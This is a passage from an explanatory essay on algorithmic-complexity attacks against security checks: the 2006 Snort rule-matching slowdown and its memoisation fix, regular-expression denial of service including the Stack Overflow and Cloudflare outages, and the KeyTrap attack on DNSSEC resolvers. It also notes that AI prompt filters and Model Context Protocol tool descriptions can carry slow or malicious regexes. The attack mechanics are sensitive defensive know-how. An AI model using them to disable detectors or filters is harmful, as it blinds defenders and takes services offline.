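For the live test, Smith and colleagues ran Snort on a 2 GHz computer that monitored a small network of web and mail servers, with 10 Mb/s of background traffic. Over five minutes they launched 300 intrusions of a type associated with Nimda, a computer worm from 2001 that Snort normally detected. They split each intrusion across many small packets, and Snort still detected all 300 in a control run. They then repeated the test while sending packets designed to slow Snort down.

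| Slow packets sent | Bandwidth needed | Intrusions detected, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 300 |
| Two every 60 seconds | 0.4 kb/s | about 220 |
| Two every 15 seconds | 1.6 kb/s | 6 |
| One every 5 seconds | 2.4 kb/s | 4 |
| One every 3 seconds | 4.0 kb/s | 0 |
| Twenty at the start, then none | 0.8 kb/s | 0 |

Sending slow packets four times as often cut detection from about 73% to 2%. Queues tend to produce sharp drops like this because a detector can clear its backlog if it has spare time between slow packets, but the backlog keeps growing once it has none. At the speed Smith and colleagues measured for the worst email rule, a 1,448-byte packet would take nearly three seconds to process, so sending one every three seconds would leave the detector almost no time for anything else.

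Snort's operators would have seen little sign of trouble. Processor use was high and an occasional port-scan warning appeared, but Snort produced no other alerts, just as on a day without attacks. MITRE's *CVE-2006-6931* (2006), the public record of the flaw, lists both processor load and a "detection outage" among its effects.

Snort missed real intrusions that it could otherwise recognise, which confirmed what Crosby and Wallach had inferred. But the test covered only one version of one product and one kind of intrusion. Smith and colleagues concluded that an attacker could disable a detector "perpetually", but they launched intrusions for only five minutes in each run. They also wrote that the attack could disable a system that blocks traffic, but the Snort they tested only monitored traffic, using a hub that gave it a copy of every packet.

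### Remembering what has already failed

Smith and colleagues repaired Snort with memoisation, which means storing intermediate results so that a program needn't compute them again. In the example with A, B, C and D, suppose Snort has matched A and B and is about to look for C. The outcome depends only on the packet and the position where the search for C begins. If Snort has already searched from that position and is still looking for a match, the earlier attempt must have failed and would fail again. The modified Snort keeps a table of the conditions it has tried and the positions where it tried them, and skips any combination already in the table.

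With the table, Snort evaluates each condition at most n times for a packet of n bytes, and each evaluation takes at most on the order of n steps. The worst-case total for k conditions is on the order of k × n² steps, so doubling the packet's size now quadruples it, however many conditions the rule has. In a small example in the study, memoisation reduced the number of evaluations from 43 to 13.

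Two refinements brought the 13 down to 5. First, some rules consist of groups of conditions that don't depend on one another's positions, so Snort never has to return to a group it has satisfied. Second, if a search for some text has failed from one position, a search for the same text from a later position can usually find only matches that Snort has already explored, so Snort can skip it. The table below shows the effect on five of the attacks, as multiples of the processing time for average traffic.

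| Type of traffic | Unmodified Snort | Basic memoisation | With refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email delivery (SMTP) | 1,501,644 | 106 | 6.1 |
| Oracle databases | 301,979 | 178 | 8.5 |
| NetBIOS (Windows networking) | 17,368 | 2,775 | 5.9 |
| Email retrieval (IMAP) | 4,329 | 87 | 4.5 |
| Microsoft SQL databases | 884 | 35 | 6.8 |

Under basic memoisation alone, the NetBIOS attack still took almost 2,800 times as long to process as average traffic. With the refinements, all seven attacks stayed within ten times the average, and Snort rejected some of the attack packets faster than it processed ordinary packets of the same type. The memoisation tables added less than 0.1% to Snort's memory use. When Smith and colleagues repeated the two live tests in which Snort had missed every intrusion, it detected all 300 both times.

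Memoisation doesn't change which packets match a rule, so it makes Snort faster without reducing what it detects. Like the balanced trees in Java 8, it needs no secret, so it still works if the attacker has read the code. Some regular expression engines also use memoisation.

Snort's developers adopted the repair, so the 2006 measurements don't describe current versions. In *Update on The Rule Matching Vulnerability published today*, Guiterman (2007) confirmed for Sourcefire, which developed Snort, that version 2.6.1 contained the fix. According to Snort's release notes (2006), that version came out on 16 November, a few weeks before Smith and colleagues presented their paper at a conference. Linux distributors disagreed about how serious the flaw was. In *CVE-2006-6931*, Debian called it a minor issue that didn't need an advisory, while Gentoo warned that detection could stop altogether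 and knew of no remedy except upgrading.

### The argument against aborting slow checks

Other researchers had already proposed more general remedies. One design that Smith and colleagues discuss aborts any operation that takes abnormally long and can hand it to a lower-priority process. Another, from Bro's creator, Vern Paxson, restarts the whole detector. Smith and colleagues accept that such measures can guarantee a minimum speed, but object that every abort or restart leaves a gap in detection, which memoisation avoids. They also considered extra hardware a poor answer, which is plausible because one packet can require a million times the usual amount of processing.

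The objection is convincing when a better algorithm is available. It is a weaker argument against work caps in general, because a detector without a cap can also miss attacks. Snort missed 300 intrusions because it spent its time finishing checks of a few worthless packets. If it had stopped checking each of those after a millisecond, only those packets would have gone unclassified, and it would have had time to inspect the ones that carried the intrusions. A cap does harm when the packet that exceeds it is itself the attack.

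An appendix to the same study describes a partial-match attack, in which a packet makes Snort begin checking many different rules instead of checking one rule over and over. Memoisation doesn't help much against this attack because no work is repeated. Against the rules for Oracle databases, such packets took about 1,000 times as long as ordinary Oracle traffic. For the other types of traffic that Smith and colleagues tested, they took 5 to 31 times as long. The researchers believed that better algorithms could reduce the problem but not remove it, because precise rules take work to evaluate. They also warned that determined attackers might achieve larger slowdowns.

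Developers also keep finding slow algorithms in detectors. Version 8.0.4 of Suricata, another open-source detector, maintained by the non-profit Open Information Security Foundation, included three fixes for work that grew with the square of the input's size. The flaws were in the search for web addresses in emails, the handling of messages from the login system Kerberos, and the inspection of data streams. Suricata's release notice rates all three as high severity. In a later Suricata notice, that level covers "possible loss of visibility or availability". OSV's *CVE-2026-31933* (2026) lists every earlier version as affected by the flaw in stream inspection, while OSV's *CVE-2026-22263* (2026) describes a similar flaw that first appeared in version 8.0.0.

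These records don't include a count of missed attacks, so they can't show that any of the flaws was as damaging as the one in Snort. But they do strengthen the case for a cap, which can limit the damage even from algorithms that nobody has examined yet, whereas memoisation fixed one algorithm that somebody had studied closely. In one further case, the flaw was the lack of a cap. According to SUSE's *CVE-2026-57227*, Suricata didn't limit how many messages of a certain type it would add to a single transaction, so an attacker could keep increasing its use of memory and processor time.

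### Where to put the cap

Snort's developers later added optional time limits that stop the inspection of a packet or suspend a rule. Snort's *Packet Performance Monitoring (PPM) Capability* describes them as a best-effort measure, because Snort checks the elapsed time only after it finishes each rule. The limits are suited to defending against partial-match attacks, in which many rules each take a little time. They would have helped much less against the 2006 attack, in which a single rule could run for seconds before the next check.

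Cisco, which now develops Snort, leaves the per-packet time limit off by default. Cisco's *Latency-Based Performance Settings* gives 256 microseconds as the standard setting when an administrator turns it on. An average packet of 1,448 bytes would have taken about 30 microseconds on the machine that Smith and colleagues used, so a strictly enforced limit of 256 microseconds would have kept processing time below nine times normal. Memoisation achieved about the same bound and still finished inspecting every packet. Cisco's *Packet latency thresholding* warns that with the time limit, "uninspected packets could contain attacks".

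Suspending a rule opens a wider gap. In Cisco's *Rule latency thresholding*, a rule that exceeds its time limit several times in a row is suspended for a set period along with related rules, and none of them can raise an alert on anyone's traffic until the period ends. Snort suspends the related rules because it evaluates them all as a single tree. The Snort developer Russ (2016) explained that when a tree runs slowly, one or more of its rules may be responsible. Snort records an event when it suspends rules and another when it restores them, so the operator knows about the gap, unlike in the 2006 test. Fjellskål (2010), a Snort user, described the choice on an overloaded machine as disabling some rules and dropping few packets, or keeping all the rules and dropping more; some traffic goes uninspected either way.

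Suricata caps the number of steps instead of the time. In *detect*, a change to Suricata's code, Antoine set a default limit of 3,000 on the nested calls made while comparing a packet's contents with the rules. The standard configuration file already contained this limit, but installations whose settings omitted it had none. Suricata's upgrade notes list the new default among the changes in version 8. Because Suricata counts inside the matching code, it can stop a single runaway rule. A step count also doesn't depend on how busy the machine is, whereas under a time limit the same packet may be fully inspected when the machine is quiet but only partly inspected under load. This difference also matters when developers set budgets for AI guards.

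A detector that can block traffic must have a policy for packets it can't process normally. Snort's packet limit fails open, since a packet that exceeds it continues without further checks. Since version 7, Suricata has instead dropped traffic by default under a range of exceptional conditions when it runs as a blocker. The upgrade notes refer users who have trouble with this to a page called "My traffic gets blocked after upgrading to Suricata 7".

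## Slow regular expressions (ReDoS)

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings. It can combine characters in sequence, choices between alternatives, and repetition, which is marked with an asterisk, so a* means any number of a's, including none. Programmers use regular expressions to check email addresses, trim spaces and search logs, and security engineers use them in firewalls and intrusion detectors. A regex engine is the program that compares a pattern with a string, and many engines retry alternatives in the way that made Snort's rules slow. ReDoS, short for regular expression denial of service, means sending text that makes an engine retry a very large number of possibilities.

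Davis, Servant and Lee, in *Using Selective Memoization to Defeat Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)*, list three conditions for an attack: a slow engine, a slow pattern, and a way for untrusted text to reach that pattern. As with hash flooding, a defender only has to remove one.

### Two ways to match a pattern

Most regular expression engines use backtracking, a method from a library that Henry Spencer wrote. When a pattern allows more than one way to continue, the engine tries one and saves the others. If it gets stuck, it goes back to the last choice and tries the next option.

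In *SoK*, a review of ReDoS research, Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024) illustrate the slowdown with two textbook patterns, a\*a\* and (aa\*)\*. Neither pattern can match the whole of a string made of 29 a's followed by a b, because neither allows a b, but a backtracking engine tries every alternative before it fails.

With a\*a\*, the alternatives are the ways to divide the a's between the two halves of the pattern. The first half can match any number of them, and the second half can match any number of the rest, so the work grows as n², or about 900 steps for 30 characters. The pattern (aa\*)\* matches any number of groups, each containing at least one a. Every a after the first can either join the current group or start a new one, so each extra a doubles the number of groupings. The work grows as 2ⁿ, or about 1.07 billion steps for 30 characters.

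An engine that performed 100 million steps a second would reject the string in nine microseconds with the first pattern and in about 11 seconds with the second. With ten more characters, the times would be 16 microseconds and about three hours. Without the final b, both patterns would match at the first attempt, so a programmer who tests a pattern only on strings it should accept may never see the problem.

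Ken Thompson published the other method in 1968. His algorithm reads the string once and keeps a list of every point in the pattern that the match could have reached. With each new character, it moves all these points forward and drops the ones that can't continue. If several routes lead to the same point, the list contains that point only once, so the algorithm never explores the billion groupings separately. For a pattern with Q points and a string of n characters, the work is at most on the order of Q² × n. With five points and 30 characters, that is roughly 750 steps, and doubling the length of the string only doubles the work.

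According to Davis and colleagues, Spencer knew about Thompson's method but preferred backtracking because it was simpler to implement and could support more features. Perl's regular expressions grew out of Spencer's library, and most later languages followed Perl.

### Stack Overflow, 2016

In July 2016 a slow regular expression took Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, offline for 34 minutes. The site used the expression to trim spaces from the ends of lines, and somebody had posted a question with a line that contained about 20,000 consecutive spaces followed by other text.

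According to the company's post-mortem, quoted in ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016), the engine started at the first space, checked all 20,000, and failed to match because they weren't at the end of the line. It then started again from the second space and checked 19,999, and so on, for a total of about 200 million checks. A program that worked backwards from the end of the line would have needed only one check to determine that there was nothing to trim.

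The growth here was only quadratic, as in a\*a\*. But the question appeared on the home page, so the engine repeated the work on every visit. Stack Overflow's load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, also used the home page to test whether a server was healthy. When the page became slow, the load balancer took the servers out of service, and the whole site went down. *lazy monitoring breaks stuff*, a blog post on the outage, blames this choice of test for the severity of the failure, since the home page must be generated afresh for every check. The health check in effect produced false positives, because the removed servers were slow at one task but otherwise worked.

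According to *When Regex Goes Wrong*, another blog post, engineers needed 10 minutes to find the cause, 14 to write a fix and 10 to deploy it. They replaced the regular expression with an ordinary string function. Nobody had attacked the site; the person who posted the question wanted help with the grid of a computer game.

### Cloudflare, 2019

Cloudflare relays and filters traffic for many websites. Its web application firewall compares requests with thousands of rules and can block those that look like attacks. On 2 July 2019, a new firewall rule used up the processing capacity of Cloudflare's servers worldwide, and visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages for 27 minutes. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) gives the company's account.

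The rule was meant to detect cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page. Its core pattern matched anything, followed by anything, followed by an equals sign. A backtracking engine has to try every way of dividing the text between the first two parts. In Graham-Cumming's simplified example, the engine takes 23 steps to match a string of three characters and 555 to match one of 22. If the equals sign is missing, it takes 4,067 steps to establish that a string of 20 characters doesn't match. Ordinary web traffic was enough to trigger the slowdown in the full pattern, which Davis and colleagues classify as quartic, meaning that the work grows as n⁴, so text twice as long takes 16 times as much work.

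Engineers had released the rule in a simulation mode, which blocks nothing and only measures a rule's false positives and false negatives on real traffic. But the firewall still had to run the pattern on every request. Like the simulation, Cloudflare's automated tests checked whether the firewall blocked attacks and let harmless requests through, but not how much processor time it used.

Other factors made the outage worse. Cloudflare normally released software over hours or days, first to its own employees and then to small groups of customers. It skipped these stages for firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new threats, and a change typically reached every machine within a few seconds. A few weeks before the outage, engineers had also mistakenly removed the firewall's protection against excessive processor use while rewriting code to make the firewall use less processor time.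 Node.js had lost its random hash seeds in much the same way.

Staff at first suspected a new kind of attack. They identified the firewall as the cause after 18 minutes, but had trouble turning it off because the login system for their internal tools ran on the network that had failed. Traffic recovered within two minutes of their disabling the firewall. They left it off for 45 minutes while they tested a repair, although Cloudflare's other protections continued to work. The firewall had accidentally failed closed, and the quickest way to restore service was to make it fail open, letting traffic through without its checks.

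Cloudflare restored the missing protection, inspected all 3,868 rules by hand, began measuring processor time in its tests, and started releasing rules in stages except in emergencies. It also decided to replace the backtracking engine with one that guarantees linear running time. Davis and colleagues report that the company moved to RE2, a Google engine that uses Thompson's method.

### How common slow patterns are

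Davis and colleagues, citing earlier surveys, estimate that 30–40% of software projects use regular expressions and that up to 10% of those expressions take more than linear time in the worst case. A 2018 study by Staicu and Pradel, which the review covers, found that 339 of 2,846 popular websites (about 12%) were vulnerable.

Estimates of how many patterns are vulnerable vary widely with the detection method. Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, cite a survey of Python modules in which only 1% of more than 400,000 patterns were vulnerable. They also ran five detection tools on 2,853 patterns from RegexLib, a public collection that programmers copy from. One tool reported 74 vulnerable patterns and another reported 608. Of all the patterns flagged in the whole study, 74% were flagged by only one tool, and just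 five patterns were flagged by all five tools. The tools disagree partly because some warnings are false alarms and partly because they look for different kinds of slow pattern.

Mahassadi and colleagues found 490 ReDoS entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, with fewer than 20 a year before 2020, 103 in 2020, and about 60 a year afterwards. These counts depend partly on how hard people look, so a rise could mean that researchers have better tools for finding slow patterns or that programmers are writing more of them.

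### From a slow pattern to a working attack

Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed 35 papers on ReDoS and found that most assumed conditions that made attacks too easy. Thirty-two assumed that an attacker could repeatedly send large requests without restriction. Only seven considered whether an attacker's text could reach the slow pattern in a complete application, rather than in a library or a fragment of code. Only one measured an attack's effect on other users.

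The assumption about requests matters because many slow patterns are polynomial, like the one at Stack Overflow, and need long inputs to do much harm. In one of the papers, inputs of 100,000 to 1 million characters caused a ten-second delay. The web servers nginx and Tomcat limit request headers to about 8,000 characters. If the work grows with the square of the length, cutting an input from 100,000 characters to 8,000 reduces a ten-second delay to about 0.06 seconds.

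The reviewers also attacked their own test servers through ten published vulnerabilities in popular libraries, while a second program measured the service ordinary users received. The official severity scores were a poor guide to the effect on service. A flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 had little effect on typical response times, while one scored 5.3 cut the server's throughput by more than 90%. In another case, inputs of 5,000 characters slowed the server badly but inputs of 10,000 had no effect, because the hosting company rejected headers of that size before they reached the application.

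Size limits are much less effective against exponential patterns. One of the ten libraries checked email addresses and rejected any longer than 60 characters, yet inputs of only 25 characters shut the server down. At 60 characters, a quadratic pattern needs about 3,600 steps and an exponential one about 10¹⁸. A size limit that keeps the work small for a quadratic pattern can therefore be far too loose for an exponential one.

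The 10% figure is thus an upper estimate of the share of patterns that could be slow, and is weak evidence of how many an attacker could use. The figure of 339 websites is closer to real exposure because Staicu and Pradel studied live sites. But they inferred which software each site was running, and the reviewers warn that this method produces both false positives and false negatives. The reviewers also found that delays of less than a second can harm a server, so some studies may have missed real problems by counting only delays of at least five or ten seconds.

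There is little evidence of actual attacks. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public description of a denial-of-service attack that used ReDoS, and they note that attackers still seem to prefer flooding targets with traffic. Mahassadi and colleagues, by contrast, found 277 (97%) of the 286 ReDoS vulnerabilities published between 2019 and 2023 on a list of exploited vulnerabilities, which they had compiled earlier from a government catalogue and three companies' data. They suggest that ReDoS may be the type of flaw attackers are most likely to exploit.

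That is hard to reconcile with their other results. None of the 490 vulnerabilities appears in the government catalogue, which they consider the most reliable source, and none has a reference to Metasploit, a common toolkit for running known exploits. Nearly half have published demonstration code, but that doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack. The 97% rate is weak evidence because it comes from a single compiled list and no described incident supports it.

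Many developers have stopped taking ReDoS warnings seriously. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that projects accepted only about half of the automatic updates that GitHub's Dependabot service proposed for ReDoS flaws, a lower share than for other security updates. They quote a critic who called such reports "malicious noise". A maintainer of npm, which installs JavaScript packages, replied to one report that users would have to attack themselves to trigger the flaw. *PUFFERDOS* (2026), which presents a tool for generating attack strings, also notes that developers tend to ignore these flaws. Bhuiyan and colleagues put some of the blame on researchers, whose scanners examine a pattern without checking whether untrusted input can reach it.

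### Repairs in the engines

Fixing the regex engine protects every program that uses it, even if the program's developers don't know which of their patterns are slow. The table lists the defences that Bhuiyan and colleagues found in nine languages.

| Language | Defence | On by default? | Reviewers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Rust | Thompson's method | Yes | Safe |
| Ruby | Memoisation and time limits (2022) | Yes | Partly safe |
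| C# (.NET) | Time limits (2012), linear-time engine (2022) | No | Partly safe |
| JavaScript (V8) | Additional linear-time engine (2020) | No | Partly safe |
| Java | Limited caching of earlier results (2016) | Yes | Partly safe |
| PHP | Limits on the number of steps | Yes | Partly safe |
| Perl | Caching and limits on the number of steps | Yes | Partly safe |
| Python | None | – | Not safe |

The designers of Go and Rust had ReDoS in mind from the start, but even a "safe" engine may need a lot of time or memory for some patterns. Although its running time is linear in the length of the text, the bound of Q² × n also depends on the pattern, and a pattern that specifies many repetitions can make Q very large.

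Ruby's developers kept the backtracking matcher and added memoisation, the technique Smith and colleagues had used to repair Snort. The table of failed attempts has at most Q × n entries, one for each combination of a point in the pattern and a position in the string, so the worst-case running time has the same bound as Thompson's method.

Memoisation uses extra memory. A pattern with 100 points and a string of a million characters could need a table of 100 million entries. Davis and colleagues, who proposed memoisation as a defence against ReDoS, proved that an engine can guarantee linear time while recording only some of the points. For the median slow pattern, this cut the table to about a tenth of its full size. Compressing the table as well kept its size constant for 90% of slow patterns, however long the string. Ruby's developers adopted the proposal but chose the simpler full table.

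The time limit in .NET, unlike Snort's, can interrupt a match in progress, because the engine checks the clock during the match. The number of steps between checks is at most proportional to the length of the input. The newer .NET engine guarantees linear time, but programmers have to enable each defence.

According to V8's documentation, a programmer can mark an individual pattern as linear to use the additional engine, or V8 can start with the ordinary engine and switch after 50,000 backtracks. Switching is an unusually good way to cap work because a match that exceeds the limit still gets a correct answer, so nobody has to choose between failing open and failing closed. But V8's developers released the additional engine as an experimental feature, and at the time of the review Node.js users still had to turn it on with a special setting.

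To measure the effect of these changes, Bhuiyan and colleagues sampled 1,000 patterns that a detection tool had flagged as slow and ran them on old and new versions of the engines, with the optional defences turned on. The number of slow matches fell substantially in the engines that had added defences. Exponential cases disappeared in C# and JavaScript but persisted in Ruby and Java, and polynomial cases persisted in JavaScript and Java. The Ruby results contradict Mahassadi and colleagues' claim that the language's improved algorithm makes ReDoS impossible. Ruby doesn't memoise matching for patterns with certain advanced features, and relies on a time limit for those.

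Backtracking is still common in 2026. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (Liu, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) lists the default engines of Python, Perl and Java among those that use it. In Python, a slow match can block every other thread in the same process because the engine holds a lock while it works, according to *Add an opt-in timeout parameter to re to mitigate catastrophic backtracking*, a proposal on the language's discussion forum. The proposer, who works for a software company, wants an optional time limit on matching and cites problems in several of the company's services.

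An attack doesn't require a malicious pattern. At Stack Overflow and Cloudflare, the companies' own engineers had written the patterns, and outsiders supplied only the text. These cases answer an objection raised in the same thread, that the threat is unrealistic because few applications let strangers supply regular expressions.

### Why adoption is partial

Thompson's method has been available for more than half a century, but it doesn't support some features that programmers now expect, such as backreferences. A backreference requires part of a string to repeat whatever an earlier part of the pattern matched. A programmer might use one to check that a closing tag in a web page has the same name as the opening tag. Thompson's algorithm saves time by merging all the routes that lead to the same point, which discards the record of what each route matched. A backtracking engine follows one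 route at a time, so it keeps that record.

Matching regular expressions with backreferences is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Go and Rust avoid the problem by leaving backreferences out. V8, .NET and Ruby support them with ordinary backtracking, so patterns that use them have no guarantee of linear-time matching.

Only a minority of patterns need such features. Liu and colleagues found backreferences in 2.4% of the 11,385 distinct patterns in a Snort rule set. For the rest, the obstacle is compatibility, because engines interpret the same pattern in slightly different ways. A 2019 study by Davis and others, which the review summarises, found differences in meaning or performance for 25% of patterns across eight languages. Programmers seldom test their patterns thoroughly, so they may not notice that a new engine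 accepts slightly different strings. In a firewall, such a difference could let an attack through or block a customer.

Developers can keep the old engine and rewrite the slow patterns, but this is laborious and can change what a pattern matches. Mahassadi and colleagues tried RegexScalpel, an automatic repair tool, on 440 RegexLib patterns that they had judged vulnerable by combining several tools' results. It proposed corrections for 339, and 332 of those passed when the researchers repeated the tests. But many of the corrections add an arbitrary limit, such as 500 repetitions, so the new pattern may reject text that the old one accepted.

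### When the engine gives up

Time and step limits are easier to add than a new algorithm, and they work with every regex feature. Davis and colleagues object that the limits are hard to set, because a strict limit rejects valid input while a loose one allows moderate attacks. When a match exceeds the limit in PHP or Perl, the program gets an error instead of an answer, and the programmer has to decide how the program handles it.

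If a regular expression engine gives up before finishing a match, a security check must decide how to treat the input, and that decision can matter more than the delay. Liu and colleagues studied Snort's use of PCRE, a widely used backtracking library that gives up after a fixed number of attempts. Backreferences, which compare a remembered piece of text with the input, are another source of slowness that earlier detection tools had overlooked. The comparison takes longer for longer pieces of text, and a backtracking engine may repeat it many times. A pattern with a single loop can then take quadratic time, although the older theory classifies it as safe because it assumes that every step takes the same time.

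The researchers found 45 previously unknown vulnerabilities of this type in the Snort rules and demonstrated four attacks. Some of the attacks slowed the evaluation of a rule by 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. Others made PCRE reach its limit and stop, so Snort raised no alert for traffic that the rule should have caught. The limit protected the processor, but the check failed open. An attacker who wants to get past a detector may prefer this outcome to a slowdown, since it takes one request and doesn't require overloading anything.

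The cap itself was reasonable, because without one the same traffic would have slowed Snort down further. The mistake is to treat an unfinished match as if the engine had found nothing. A program can distinguish the two results and, when a match is unfinished, refuse the item, raise an alert or send the item to a slower check.

### Regular expressions in AI software

Software that works with AI models uses the same regex engines as other software. Like Cloudflare's firewall, a filter that checks users' prompts against a list of forbidden patterns runs on every request and processes text written by strangers. If the engine backtracks, one slow pattern in the list is enough to create a ReDoS vulnerability. Language models can also write slow patterns. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, often produced patterns with polynomial worst cases.

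Some AI applications also accept regular expressions from outside sources. *Four AI Stack Risks bundler-audit Won't Flag* (Bizzinotto, 2026) describes a Ruby library that connects applications to external tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to use other software. The library compiles regular expressions that arrive in the tools' descriptions, so whoever runs a tool can choose patterns for the application's regular expression engine to process.

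Her warning was prompted by several flaws in Ruby that let a specially written pattern corrupt a program's memory, which is more dangerous than slowing the program down. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had found that attackers could use the flaws to run their own code on its servers. Ruby's developers released fixes in October 2026, and six days later the US government's cybersecurity agency added one of the flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Mahassadi and colleagues had found no ReDoS flaws in that catalogue.

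The security company Paraxial.io points out in *Paraxial.io for Ruby 1.5.0 Finds Regexps Built From User Input* (2026) that Ruby's time limit gave no protection, because it applies to matching and these flaws took effect earlier, while Ruby was compiling the pattern. Limiting pattern length didn't reliably help either, because short patterns could trigger some of the flaws. For applications that can't upgrade immediately, Paraxial.io recommends treating outside text as literal characters, so users can still search for a word but can no longer supply a pattern.

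## KeyTrap and the cost of checking DNS signatures

Engineers could speed up Snort and many regular expression engines without changing their answers, because most of the slow work was repetition. KeyTrap, an algorithmic complexity attack that researchers disclosed in 2024, exploits DNS signature checks, which cannot be sped up this way. A single DNS response could keep a server busy for minutes or hours with work that an internet standard required.

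The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A resolver is a server that looks up names for users, and most people use one run by their internet provider or a company such as Google. DNSSEC extends DNS so that a resolver can confirm that an answer is authentic. The owner of a domain signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which the resolver uses to check the signatures. If no signature passes, the resolver returns an error instead of an address, so DNSSEC fails closed.

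### Why the checks multiply

Many domains have several keys and signatures at once. When an owner replaces a key, the old and new ones overlap for a while. SIDN's *Until recently, all DNS software and services were apparently vulnerable to DoS* describes this overlap as routine. An owner may also publish keys for both an old and a new cipher, or have two companies sign the same domain.

Each signature identifies its key by a key tag, a 16-bit number computed from the key. There are only 65,536 possible tags, so two keys can share one. Under Arends and colleagues' *DNSSEC Protocol Modifications* (2005), part of the current standard, a resolver "MUST try each matching" key until one works or none remain. A 2013 addition recommends also trying every signature before rejecting a record. Both rules are meant to keep websites reachable when one key or signature is outdated or misconfigured.

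With k keys that share a tag and s signatures, the resolver makes up to k × s checks. Ten of each can therefore require 100 checks, and doubling both numbers quadruples the work. The resolver stops at the first success, so it makes all the checks only when every combination fails. Each check is a public-key calculation that takes roughly a thousandth of a second, whereas comparing two strings in the Perl experiment took less than two millionths of a second.

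Keys that share a tag resemble strings that share a bucket in a hash table, but the fixes for hash flooding don't work here. A secret seed can't be used because the domain's owner and every resolver have to compute the same tag. Memoisation doesn't help because each pair of key and signature needs a different calculation. The attacker also owns the malicious domain and can choose all the keys and signatures in it.

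### What a single response did

In *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024) tested the main resolver programs in an isolated laboratory, normally on one processor core. Their malicious domain had 582 keys with the same tag and 340 invalid signatures, which makes 197,880 combinations of key and signature. An ordinary client sent ten lookups a second during the attack, and the researchers counted a lookup as lost if it got no answer within five seconds.

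| Resolver | Stall after one request | What lengthened or shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| BIND 9 | 58,632 seconds (about 16 hours) | Slow method of choosing the next key |
| Unbound | 1,014 seconds (about 17 minutes) | Five automatic retries |
| Akamai CacheServe | 186 seconds | – |
| Stubby | 184 seconds | – |
| PowerDNS | 170 seconds | – |
| Knot | 51 seconds | Room for only 126 keys |

At about a millisecond each, 197,880 checks take a little over three minutes, which is close to how long Akamai, Stubby and PowerDNS took. Unbound took 176 seconds with retries turned off and about six times as long with them on.

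BIND took 16 hours mostly because of its own code, which searched the list of keys from the beginning before each check to find one it had not yet tried. With 582 keys and 340 signatures, it inspected a key about 58 million times. Nobody would notice the inefficiency in a domain with two or three keys. Knot fared better because its small key buffer happened to protect it. Its developers regarded the buffer's size as a bug and fixed it in the patched version.

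On Unbound, an ordinary lookup in a signed domain took about 811,500 processor instructions and the attack took about 1.7 trillion, roughly two million times as many. Most of the stalled resolvers could not return addresses they already had in memory, because the stalled thread also handled those requests. Akamai's resolver used a separate thread for them.

A 16-hour stall does not necessarily disable a whole resolver, because resolvers in real use normally run several threads and one request stalls only one of them. When Heftrig and colleagues gave Unbound two threads, about half of the ordinary lookups still succeeded. But a sustained attack on a four-thread Unbound, with one request every 6.9 seconds on average, blocked 99.999% of ordinary lookups throughout the two-hour test. The researchers considered that rate too low to trigger rate limits.

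Google, Cloudflare, OpenDNS and Quad9 confirmed that their public resolvers were vulnerable too. The researchers' institute, ATHENE, announced in *Serious Vulnerability in the Internet Infrastructure* that an attacker "could completely disable large parts of the worldwide Internet". APNIC (2024), the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, began its published reply with "Really?" and called the language dramatic. The laboratory results show that one attacker could stop one resolver with little effort. The claim about large parts of the internet is an extrapolation from the share of web users, about 31% at the time, who relied on resolvers that check signatures.

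### Why nobody noticed for 24 years

The requirement to try every key dates from a 1999 version of the standard. BIND had contained the vulnerable code since at least August 2000 and Unbound since August 2007. Heftrig and colleagues told the vendors privately on 2 November 2023, and the flaw became public on 13 February 2024.

The flaw was almost invisible in ordinary operation. Among the million most popular domains, the researchers found only two with keys that shared a tag, and neither had more than two such keys. A resolver could serve all million domains for decades without checking a signature against more than two keys.

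Reviewers of the standard had a different difficulty, because each rule is sensible by itself. The danger comes only from combining three of them: tags need not be unique, the resolver must try all the keys, and it should try all the signatures. A speaker at a 2019 conference did raise concerns about shared tags, and a bachelor's student in the Netherlands looked for an attack but didn't produce a working one. Without a demonstration, vendors left their software unchanged, much as most language developers had done after the first warning about hash flooding.

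*LAPRAD* (2025) reports that a language model arrived at the same attack in seven prompts. KeyTrap had been public for well over a year, so the model may have learned it from its training data, and the result is little evidence of whether it could have found the flaw first.

### A flaw in the specification

The 1987 DNS specification already listed "bound the amount of work" as the first priority for resolver designers. Arends and colleagues repeated the requirement in 2005, but put it in a passage about proving that a name does not exist, several pages after the rule about trying every key.

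In *BIND 9 Security Release and Multi-Vendor Vulnerability Handling*, the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which develops BIND, quotes the 1987 advice and concludes that KeyTrap was an implementation problem. It attributes the problem partly to "a lack of imagination" among developers and partly to the absence of an explicit warning in the standard. Heftrig and colleagues instead consider KeyTrap a flaw in the design of DNSSEC.

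The researchers have the better case, because the standard's instruction to try every key was exact, while its instruction to limit the work was vague and gave no number. If a domain publishes enough keys, no program can follow both. Every resolver in the study followed the instruction to try every key, although different teams had written them over many years. All of them would have passed a test of compliance with that instruction, and a resolver that gave up early would have failed it.

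Using several independent programs usually limits the damage from a bug, because the others are unlikely to share it, but not when the bug is in the specification they all implement. *Heads-up Talk* (Li and Qiu, 2026) describes the opposite kind of specification flaw, in which DNS standards leave something undefined and developers fill the gap differently. One standard requires resolvers to discard malformed responses but doesn't define "malformed", and the 28 programs tested all behaved differently.

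KeyTrap worked because resolvers searched thoroughly for any reason to accept a record, which let whoever wrote the record control how long the search lasted. The same problem can arise in any check that does more computation on difficult cases, including a reasoning guard that writes a longer analysis of a confusing text.

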